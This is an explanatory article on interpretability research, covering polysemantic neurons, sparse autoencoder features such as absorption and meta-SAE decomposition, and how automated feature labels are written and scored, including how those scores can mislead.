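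Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they know all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and researchers couldn't tell this from either label.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million feed-forward neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles remain unexplained, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. There are also more than a trillion possible pairs of neurons, too many to check one by one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) adds that separate groups of neurons can often do the same job, so a good account of one group may be incomplete.

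Cammarata responds to the problem of scale by arguing that each explanation narrows down the others, as in a crossword. If researchers know what the neurons in one layer detect, there are fewer plausible explanations for a neuron that takes input from them. He thinks understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. This could help researchers catch mistakes in individual labels, since a wrong label should conflict with the labels of connected neurons. It is less likely to help with rare behavior, because those labels may leave out the same rare cases.

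Some other readers called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while others considered it unremarkable. In a post that thezvi quotes, Evžen Wybitul places Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, among those who thought it merely "fine". This summary is second-hand and omits Gao's reasons, so it is a weak objection.

### Does a chain of spellings count as one concept?

Changing one letter at a time turns "cat" into "dog": "cat", "cot", "cog", "dog". Each word is spelled almost like the one before it, but "cat" and "dog" share no letters. Both are pets, but the chain connects them only by spelling. Each item in a chain can resemble the next even when the first and last have nothing in common.

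The "iy" neuron has the same structure. The description "strings that contain 'iy'" covers "diy" and "Riyadh" but not "do it yourself", while "home repairs without a professional" covers "diy" and "do it yourself" but not "Riyadh". Neither covers all three. If polysemantic means that no single description covers a neuron's responses, this neuron is polysemantic, even if Cammarata is right about how it developed. Recursive generalization can explain why the responses share a neuron even if they are not one concept.

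How much this matters depends on which responses remain at the end of training. If the neuron hardly fires on "iy" in other words, "DIY" is a good description with a few exceptions. If "Riyadh" activates it as strongly as "diy", a researcher who relies on that description will be wrong about many texts. Researchers could tell which is the case from the neuron's activations on ordinary text, but not from its history.

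The items in a list can also all share one hidden property, rather than being linked in a chain. *The Beauty of Something Grown* invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that all of them are manufactured in Italy. If that is the shared property, the neuron should also respond to Italian espresso machines, and it should respond less to a shotgun made in Belgium.

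With names, a chain could start from spelling and end with something quite different. A neuron might first respond to the token "Swift", then to "Taylor Swift", and then to other pop singers. The texts that activate it most strongly could include one about Adele and a headline about "swift action", which have no direct connection. Partial matching would explain the headline and a shared category would explain Adele, but only the neuron's growth from the token to the category would explain why it responds to both.

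### What training checkpoints could show

Recursive generalization is a claim about how neurons develop, so the most direct evidence would come from watching one develop. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, are available for some open models, including Pythia and OLMo. A researcher could choose a neuron in the finished model, run the same texts through every checkpoint, and record the neuron's activation on each text.

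The invented numbers below show what the result could look like if the "iy" neuron developed as Cammarata describes.

| Text | Early in training | Middle of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iy" in other words | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| "diy" | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| "do it yourself" | 0 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

The phrase "do it yourself" begins to activate the neuron only after "diy" has become important, while the original response fades. This explanation would be much less convincing if the phrase had appeared before "diy", or if both had appeared alongside several unrelated phrases.

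The order alone would be weak evidence, though, because models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. A neuron could respond to "iy" first just because those letters appear in many words. The researcher would need control phrases that are as common as "do it yourself" but have no connection with "diy". If the neuron learns to respond to connected phrases much more often than to the control phrases, frequency can't be the whole explanation.

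A mixture could also be left over from the start of training, a possibility that neither account emphasizes. A network begins with random weights, so each neuron at first responds to an arbitrary collection of text, and training could remove most of that collection but not all of it. Checkpoints would then show the unrelated response shrinking from the start, rather than appearing later and growing as a new branch would.

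The researcher should draw neurons at random, to avoid picking only those that are easy to explain, and write down the expected order before looking at the earlier checkpoints. The neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven" would be a good addition because it comes from the Pythia family and no obvious chain links the two phrases. If a connecting phrase activated the neuron halfway through training and later stopped doing so, that would be strong evidence for recursive generalization. If both phrases activated the neuron from the start, or the second began to activate it without any link to the first, the neuron would be a better example of superposition or of an accident that training never removed.

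## Whether sparse autoencoders separate the person from the spelling

Researchers can choose how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, whereas a finished model's neurons are fixed. With enough latents, an autoencoder could have one for Taylor Swift, one for the string "Swift" and one for fast movement, so no latent would have to respond to all three. Much of the method's appeal came from the hope that it would separate the concepts that superposition packs into the same neurons. Larger autoencoders do have latents for more specific things. But training also rewards latents that combine a person with a spelling, and it can prevent a latent from activating on text that fits its label.

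### What a larger dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error fell if a latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the smaller dictionary already covered the same material. They found that 657 latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary had no close counterpart in the 768-latent one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". A larger dictionary could likewise have a latent for a person who has none in a smaller one.

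Many of the other latents in a larger dictionary are narrower versions of latents in the smaller one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting doesn't always follow differences in meaning. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bart, Michael and Patrick, 2024), a forum post on the same work, describes a latent for the word "talk" that became seven latents when the dictionary doubled in size. One of the seven fires on "talk" as a noun and another on "talk" as the first word of a sentence. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A larger dictionary could therefore split "Swift" by its position in the sentence without separating the singer from the novelist.

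### Why the sparsity penalty favors bundles

Suppose a mention of Taylor Swift adds directions for the spelling "Swift", pop music and fame to the residual stream, each at strength 1. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An autoencoder could copy this with three latents, at a total strength of 3, or with a single latent whose writing vector points along the sum of the three directions. That sum has length √3, so the single latent needs a strength of only about 1.73.

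A single latent for all three properties and three separate latents both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single latent has a lower sparsity penalty. Its total strength is 42% lower, and it counts as one active latent instead of three. For n properties of this kind, the total strength is n with separate latents and √n with a single latent.

A bundle takes up a dictionary entry that is useful only for text about one person. In a small dictionary, a general latent for pop music would reduce the error more. A larger dictionary has more entries to spare for bundles, and the people most likely to get one are those the training text mentions often.

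A sparse autoencoder can combine two properties in one latent even if they don't always occur together. Leask and colleagues give the example of pictures of colored shapes, with three colors and three shapes in every combination. Six latents could represent them, one for each color and one for each shape, with two active for each picture. A dictionary with nine latents could instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active for each picture. The larger dictionary contains no new information, but the sparsity penalty favors it.

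### Taking the Einstein latent apart

To test whether real latents are bundles, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 writing vectors of a GPT-2 Small autoencoder. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a set of 2,304 directions, called meta-latents, using an average of four per vector. Because there are far fewer meta-latents than writing vectors, the meta-SAE has to find directions that many latents share.

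Bart and colleagues give the result for latent 11329, which fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds its writing vector from six parts:

| What the meta-latent represents | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words that start with a capital E | 0.19 |

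Five of the six parts concern the man. The sixth and smallest, the capital E, concerns the spelling of his name. If all the vectors have length 1 and the six directions are at right angles, each part's squared strength is its share of the Einstein vector. The six parts together make up about 37% of the vector, and the capital E alone makes up about 4%. These figures are rough because the directions probably overlap a little. The rest of the vector may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

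Across the whole dictionary, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the writing vectors. To test whether the parts make sense as descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, so "science" alone would often be enough to pick out Einstein. Including the dictionary's latent for Thomas Edison, whose writing vector is very similar to Einstein's, would have made the test harder.

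Other latents have a spelling part too. A rugby latent includes a part for words that start with "R", though Bart and colleagues admit this example is slightly cherry-picked. Some parts are harder to understand. The most common meta-latent contributes to 2% of all latents and has no clear meaning, so it may just be an average of whatever the others leave out.

Some evidence suggests that the model can use the parts separately. In an informal test on three cities, Bart and colleagues found a combination of meta-latents that made GPT-2 favor French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, while still placing the city in Japan. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent would also have changed where the model placed the city.

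Leask and colleagues trained the meta-SAE on the decoder alone, so all these results concern what a latent adds to the reconstruction, not when it fires. The capital E component of the Einstein latent doesn't mean that the latent fires on "Edison" or "Europe", and it can't explain why a name latent would fire on unrelated text with a similar spelling. The component matters because of its effect on other latents.

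### How a spelling latent goes silent

If the latent for a word already encodes the word's first letter, a general latent for that letter is redundant on that word. Chanin and colleagues found that the general latent can then stop firing on the word, which they call feature absorption.

"A is for Absorption" studies feature absorption in Gemma 2 2B using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. For each letter, the paper trains a linear classifier on the residual stream to recognize tokens that start with that letter, then looks for the latent whose reading vector is most similar to the classifier. First letters are useful for this because anyone can check the right answer for every token.

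In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for an early layer, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S". It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines how often its firings are correct with how many of the right tokens it fires on. But it did not fire on "short", although the classifier detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired instead.

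The researchers then checked whether latent 1085 was encoding the first letter of "short" in place of latent 6510. Its writing vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so the two latents contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085's writing vector, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

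This happens because one concept always comes with another. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, but so do many other words. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial setting with four concepts, represented by directions at right angles, and an autoencoder with four latents. When the concepts appeared independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. They then made one change, allowing concept 1 to appear only with concept 0. The latent for concept 1 now output both concepts, and the latent for concept 0 fired only when concept 1 was absent.

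In this setting, concept 0 appeared in 25% of the inputs and concept 1 in 5%, so the latent for concept 0 didn't fire in a fifth of the cases where its concept was present. The reconstruction was still perfect, so the reconstruction error didn't reveal the problem. Superposition couldn't have caused it, because the concepts' directions didn't overlap. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss when concepts form a hierarchy like this.

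### Measuring absorption

The absorption rate for a letter takes several steps to calculate. The researchers first find all the latents that represent the letter, in case it has split into uppercase and lowercase latents. They collect the tokens on which all these latents stay silent although the classifier recognizes the letter. For each token, they then estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's correct answer. They count an absorption if one latent has a much larger effect than the rest and its writing vector points at least slightly in the direction of the letter. The rate is

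absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of tokens the classifier gets right

For example, suppose the classifier correctly recognizes 1,000 tokens that start with S. The S latents miss 120 of them, and in 40 of those cases a single other latent represents the S instead. The absorption rate is 4% (40 of 1,000). The other 80 misses have another cause or don't meet the strict definition of absorption.

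Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. They consider their figures underestimates, because the measure leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several latents or where the general latent still fires weakly. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the original token has little effect.

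Changing the number of active latents reduces one kind of error but increases another. With few active latents, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many tokens. With many, they missed fewer tokens but fired on more wrong ones. None of the autoencoders did as well as the simple linear classifier.

### What absorption would do to a name

A name has the same kind of hierarchy. Nearly every text that names Taylor Swift contains the token "Swift", but many texts with that token are about something else. In an invented example, a model represents the spelling and the singer as perpendicular directions of length 1. The table compares two latents that keep these concepts separate with two latents after absorption.

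| Text | Separate: "Swift" latent | Separate: singer latent | Absorbed: "Swift" latent | Absorbed: singer latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Taylor Swift" in a concert review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| "Jonathan Swift" in a history of satire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Swift" in the headline "Voters Demand Swift Action" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The singer who made *Folklore*" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

After absorption, the "Swift" latent fires on the novelist and the headline but not on the singer. Only the dictionary differs between the two versions of the table. The model's internal state is the same in both and contains the spelling in all of the first three texts. A researcher looking at the latent could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the model has separated the singer from the spelling of her name. To check, the researcher could train a linear classifier for "Swift" on the residual stream. If the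 classifier detects the token in the concert review while the latent stays at zero, absorption is the likely reason.

The last row shows why absorption may be less complete for people than for first letters. A text can refer to the singer without her surname, whereas "short" always contains its S. The absorbed singer latent combines the spelling and person directions equally, so it reconstructs this text poorly. At its best strength of 0.71, it supplies half of the singer's direction and an equal amount of the spelling direction, which should be absent. This causes more error the more often people refer to her by a nickname or a description.

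A large dictionary could avoid the error by having one latent for the name "Taylor Swift" and another for references to her in other words. The first latent would fail the alias and description probes even though the model connects all the references to one person. So a name latent that responds only to the spelling may result from how the autoencoder divides these references and be weak evidence of how the model represents her.

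Absorption could affect other general latents in the same way. For example, the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 fires on Michael Jordan. In a wider dictionary with a separate latent for Jordan, the Jordan latent could also carry the familiarity signal, and the known-entity latent could stop firing on his name, even though it is one of the most famous in the set.

### How much of a dictionary is surface form

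These examples don't show how common spelling latents are. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed dictionaries for Qwen3.5-9B by drawing 1,000 latents at random from the 65,536 in each. For each latent, a judge model read ten passages from different documents that strongly activated it, then assigned the latent to one of three levels. The examples in the table are invented.

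| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages | Three passages about Taylor Swift and seven with nothing in common |
| 1 | One rule about surface form, which needs no context, explains at least eight | The token "Swift" appears in all ten |
| 2 | One coherent meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six | Seven passages describe the end of a romance in different words |

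A latent passed only if it was at level 2 and no rule about surface form was enough to explain it. In a standard dictionary, which encodes one token at a time, 17.2% of the latents passed. With 1,000 latents, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way.

The other 82.8% include latents at level 0, which follow no clear rule, so they aren't all spelling latents. The rubric also counts named entities as surface form, alongside exact tokens, fixed phrases and punctuation. A good entity latent for Taylor Swift would therefore fail if at least eight of its ten passages mentioned her by name, which they probably would. The census shows that only a minority of latents respond to meanings that go beyond particular words and names, but it can't separate latents for people from latents for spellings.

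Autoencoders can find latents for spellings even in a language model that hasn't been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In one version they randomized all the weights, including the token embeddings, so the models retained nothing from training about language or famous people.

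One latent from a fully randomized model fired on "Stark" in "Tony Stark" (the comic-book hero Iron Man), "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions". Its activations were 77.5, 80 and 77.5 respectively, so it responded almost equally to the hero and the town. Another fired on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in a passage about Christian leaders. In a model with its original embeddings but otherwise random weights, a latent fired on "lat" in the surname of the writer Sergei Dovlatov, in "superlativeness" and in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*.

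This happens because a token has the same embedding every time it appears, even if that embedding is random. The random layers change the vector but preserve enough information for an autoencoder to identify the token. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, automated scores for the latents' explanations fell to about chance. With fixed embeddings, the scores were often similar to those from the trained model, especially in the larger models.

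A latent that fires on "Stark" in a trained model is no evidence that the model has learned who Tony Stark is. A latent that fires on both "Tony Stark" and "Iron Man's inventor", but not on "Starkville", would be better evidence, because the model has to learn from training that the two phrases describe the same person.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find only such features in trained models. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread was greater in later layers, which fits the idea that latents there respond more to meaning. In randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't increase with depth in the same way. These are averages over 100 latents per autoencoder, so they can't show what any particular name latent does.

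### Comparing latents with the model's own units

Even if many latents respond to spelling, they could still be an improvement on the model's own units. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Gemma 2 2B. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not channels of a feed-forward block, so its results don't apply directly to entity cells.

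For each of several classes, such as nouns and verbs, one study found the 80 units with the highest average activation, then counted how many units were on every class's list. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the model itself, about 18% in a dictionary of 16,000 latents, and lower still in a dictionary of 65,000.

They also measured how well a unit's activation distinguishes the classes. The score is 0 if the unit has the same range of activations for every class and 1 if the ranges don't overlap. The scores below are averages over all units.

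| Classes | Hidden state | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (7 types) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The latents score higher in every row, but the scoring method favors them. Fereidouni and colleagues give the maximum score to any unit whose activations all come from one class. A latent that fires on a single word gets the maximum automatically, and one that fires on two random words has a one in seven chance of getting it if there are seven equally common classes. Coordinates of the hidden state are almost never exactly zero, so they can't benefit from this.

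The named-entity scores also do little to distinguish a person from the spelling of their name. A latent for the string "Einstein" and a latent for the man would both fire mostly on words in the class of people, so both would score close to 1. The score measures how well a latent's activations separate and doesn't count the cases it misses, so a "starts with S" latent would lose nothing by failing to fire on "short". This is why wider dictionaries can score better here and still have more absorption.

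The latents were more useful than the hidden state for removing a concept from the model, but only when the researchers reduced each activation in proportion to how typical it was of the concept. With this method, the latents did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers instead set the relevant units to zero, the latents did better in only 19 of 40. Many latents evidently still carry more than the concept being removed.

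### Repairs and what they cost

One way to discourage bundles is to penalize them during training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the main autoencoder and a meta-SAE at the same time. If the meta-SAE can easily rebuild a latent's writing vector d from a few shared directions, the main autoencoder receives a penalty:

p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ is the meta-SAE's copy of d, and σ² sets how close the copy must be to count as good. The penalty is 1 for a perfect copy and close to 0 for a poor one. The average penalty over all latents, multiplied by a weight λ, is added to the training loss. This pushes the main autoencoder toward directions that the meta-SAE can't assemble from parts.

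Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large using 20,480 autoencoder latents, with an average of 64 active per token. The table shows three of the settings. Co-occurrence measures how much more or less often pairs of latents activate together than they would by chance. The last column shows how much the language model's prediction loss increases when the autoencoder's copy replaces the original activations.

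| Setting | Change in co-occurrence | Change in reconstruction error | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | 2.5% |
| λ = 0.1, σ² = 3 | −3.5% | +1.8% | 2.7% |
| λ = 0.3, σ² = 1 | −7.5% | +9.3% | 3.1% |
| λ = 1, σ² = 1 | +2.8% | +19.6% | 3.5% |

The number of active latents was the same throughout, so the penalty's downside appears as reconstruction error. The strongest penalty made both measures worse. At the setting Levinson selected (λ = 0.3), an automated score for the latents' explanations rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, an increase of 7.6%. Only 51.6% of the matched pairs of latents improved.

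The clearest example is the word "too". Without the penalty, one latent fired on both of its meanings. With the penalty, separate latents fired on "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". The uses of "Swift" would have to be separated in the same way. But the explanation of the original latent scored 0.727, while the explanations of the two new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174. Narrower latents can evidently be harder to describe than the mixed latent they replace, perhaps because "the word 'too'" is an easy rule to state.

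The penalty could cause trouble for latents that represent people. Einstein's writing vector points partly along the directions for science, fame and Germany, so the penalty would push it away from them. The latent might then represent only what is unique to Einstein, leaving the shared properties to other latents. Or the dictionary might lose its Einstein latent, though Levinson acknowledges that such a latent may be a good use of a dictionary entry. Running the six name probes on both dictionaries would show which happens. The evidence for larger models is preliminary, because the autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B hadn't finished training when Levinson chose the settings.

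Levinson describes a simpler related method, OrtSAE, which penalizes pairs of writing vectors for being too similar. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a few shared directions explain the similarity.

Wang and colleagues change the autoencoder's input. Their best version for finding meanings averages the model's activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and encodes only the average. In the census, 34.8% of its latents passed, about twice the share for the standard dictionary. The researchers also rewrote texts about someone revising a plan to remove cue words such as "wait". A latent from the averaging version still detected 66% of the rewritten texts, while latents from the token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. This test was hard for the token-level dictionaries because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their latents.

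Averaging over a passage discards the position of a name. In a passage of 128 tokens, "Taylor Swift" may account for only two, or less than 2% of the average. A passage-level latent could respond to a passage about her even if her surname never appears. But it can't show which token made it fire, so it can't replace a token-level latent in a study of how the model processes the name itself.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that training methods that build hierarchies into the dictionary might prevent absorption, and that meta-SAEs might help undo it. A researcher can also read several latents together. Combining the latents for "l" and "L" detects the letter noticeably better than using either alone. To detect the string "Swift" this way, a researcher would have to combine the general spelling latent with the latents for every person, company or place called Swift that is famous enough to have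 its own.

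## How explanations are written and scored, and what they miss

The explanation scores in Levinson's experiment come from an automated procedure, because people can't describe and test millions of features by hand. One language model describes each feature and another tests the description. But this procedure can give a high score to the label "Michael Jordan, the basketball player" even if the feature mostly fires on text that has nothing to do with him.

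### Writing a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI, with GPT-4 writing the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned it into an open-source pipeline for sparse autoencoders. It works like this:

1. Record every latent's activations over a large sample of text, here 10 million tokens.
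2. For each latent, collect passages on which it fires. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens.
3. Mark the tokens on which it fires, list their activations, and ask a language model for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give the description to a second language model, the scorer, together with new passages, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

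Labels for a million latents cost about $200 this way.

Scoring can catch a bad label. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, sampled many candidate labels for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one with the best score. One neuron in the last layer responds to a spelling, and a candidate that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ" scored 0.86 out of 1. Two candidates that gave the neuron a meaning scored much lower. The one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and the one about technical information and official documents scored 0.01.

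### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The scoring method of 2023 is called simulation. The scorer predicts an activation for every token in the test passages, and the score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship. If the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, the predictions 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5 score 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale.

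Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that OpenAI's researchers labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL by running 50,000 passages through the model and showing GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. Most labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took this score to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's behavior on the texts that activated it most strongly, which is a narrower claim than saying the label accounts for most of the neuron's activations.

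Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests that ask only yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. A common way to score the answers is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

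In fuzzing, a passage with the wrong tokens marked counts as inactive. Chance is 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that, with the same scorer, scoring explanations for 100,000 features would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores matched these ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

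In fuzzing, a label that identifies the right tokens but the wrong context can still score well. For example, a feature might fire on "Jordan" only when the text is about the player, but be labeled "the word 'Jordan'". If the wrong marks fall on other words in the same passages, such as "scored" or "the", the scorer gets every item right. Detection would expose the mistake only if the inactive passages include some about the country or another Jordan.

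### A feature that fires 1,000 times

The table shows an invented feature with the label "this person". A look-alike is a text that shares a string with the person's name but refers to something else.

| Firings | The person | Look-alikes | Precision of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Other 900 | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| All 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 40% |

The feature fires on 400 of the 500 mentions of the person in the text sample, so recall is 80%. Someone who read the 20 or even the 100 texts on which the feature fires most strongly would have no reason to doubt the label.

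Researchers define these two terms inconsistently. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, treats the label as a prediction of when the feature fires, which swaps the figures. By its definitions, this label has a precision of 80%, because the feature fires on 400 of the 500 texts that fit the label, and a recall of 40%, because the label fits 400 of the feature's 1,000 firings.

A detection test could give this label almost any score, depending on which passages it includes. The next table assumes a scorer that always judges correctly whether a passage mentions the person.

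| Active passages | Inactive passages | Active accepted | Inactive rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest 100 firings | Random web text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A random sample of all firings | Random web text | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| A random sample of all firings | Mentions of the person on which the feature is silent | 40% | 0% | 20% |

The last test is deliberately hard because it uses only the 100 mentions that the feature missed. But the first resembles how researchers have often scored features. Choi and colleagues, following OpenAI, used the 20 passages that activated the feature most strongly and five random ones.

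### Passages from the top of the range

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from only the passages that activated a latent most strongly with labels written from a wider sample. For each of more than 500 latents, they tested the labels on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten from each tenth of the activation range. Labels written from the strongest activations were more concise and better at rejecting inactive text, but they accounted for fewer activations overall, and their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened.

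A wider sample can instead make the label too broad. From the strongest 100 firings in the invented example, a language model would probably write "Michael Jordan". From all 1,000, it might write "Jordan and similar strings", which covers more of the firings but also much text that doesn't activate the feature. A better label would list the person and the look-alikes separately.

Some recent work tests labels on weak activations as well as strong ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which the label's author sees up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the feature's firings. The evaluation uses up to 50 active passages from the same four quarters, taken from different articles. This would reveal the low precision in the invented example. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows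 the label's author passages on which the feature is inactive. The scorer then sorts new passages by how strongly they activate the feature, so a label has to predict both weak and strong firings.

Not every study does this yet. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which examines how reliable these scores are, still uses a detection test that compares the passages that activate a feature most strongly with random ones.

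### Inactive passages that are too easy

The second weakness is in the inactive passages. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A test can detect that the first is too broad only if it includes passages such as "the bus stop", on which the feature does not fire. In the 2023 paper that introduced the method, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding the "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that explanations were too broad.

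Random samples of text rarely include namesakes. Suppose mentions of other people called Jordan account for one token in 100,000. A random passage of 32 tokens then has about a 0.03% chance of containing one, and a set of 50 such passages has about a 1.6% chance. In nearly every test, a scorer would reject the same inactive passages whether the label was "Michael Jordan" or "anyone called Jordan", even if the feature fires only for the player.

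One way to find harder passages is to use those on which a similar latent fires. EleutherAI proposed this in 2024, measuring similarity between the latents' writing vectors, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to 50 such passages to its test. For a Michael Jordan latent, these passages might concern LeBron James or the Chicago Bulls. They would show that "basketball players" is too broad a label, but they might not include the kingdom of Jordan, since its latent could have quite a different writing vector. The name probes described earlier, such as another person with the same name, would supply such cases.

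Researchers can also write such tests by hand. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, which ruled out the label "Python error", but not on misspellings in English prose, which ruled out "typo". In code without misspellings, it fired on division by zero and invalid inputs, which is consistent with the label "code error".

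EleutherAI describes a simpler test for a suspected string feature, which is to place a token that activates it among 19 random tokens. If the feature still fires, it doesn't need a meaningful context. Many features in GPT-2's early layers did still fire. A feature that fires on "Jordan" among random tokens is responding at least partly to the string, whatever the passages that activate it most strongly are about.

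*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this kind of investigation with an AI agent that proposes competing explanations, writes prompts meant to tell them apart, and revises the explanations after seeing the activations. The paper reports better explanations than a single attempt produces, both for Gemma 2 and for neurons in models whose weights are mostly zero. The agent would still have to come up with the kingdom, or "fjords", before it could test them.

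### Labels that are too vague to fail

Some labels avoid errors by leaving out the important information. On Neuronpedia, a latent from an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "the presence of a specific name or keyword related to a person". It fires on about one token in 6,000, much less often than web text mentions people, so it probably does respond to something specific. But the label doesn't specify whether that is a name or a keyword, or which one. The tokens the latent promotes most, including "ARD", "olem" and "inke", don't make this clear either.

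The labels of other latents have the same gap. On Neuronpedia, a latent in a much later layer of the model is labeled "references to a specific name, likely a notable person in sports or entertainment", and a Gemma 2 latent is labeled "references to a specific person's name". A GPT-2 Small latent has two labels from different language models. Both mention only public figures, but Neuronpedia lists "enhagen", the end of "Copenhagen", as the token the latent promotes most. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such labels are.

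The passages can clarify an ambiguous label. Neuronpedia labels one GPT-2 latent "people's names, specifically a person named Jonathan". The passages that activate it most strongly mention the technology reporter Jonathan Fildes (51.04), the hockey goalkeeper Jonathan Quick (51.03) and the comics writer Jonathan Hickman (50.81), so the latent evidently responds to the first name rather than to one man. Its other label, "mentions of the name 'Jonathan'", describes this correctly. All three passages would count as matches for either label, so scoring wouldn't reveal that the first label could mislead a reader.

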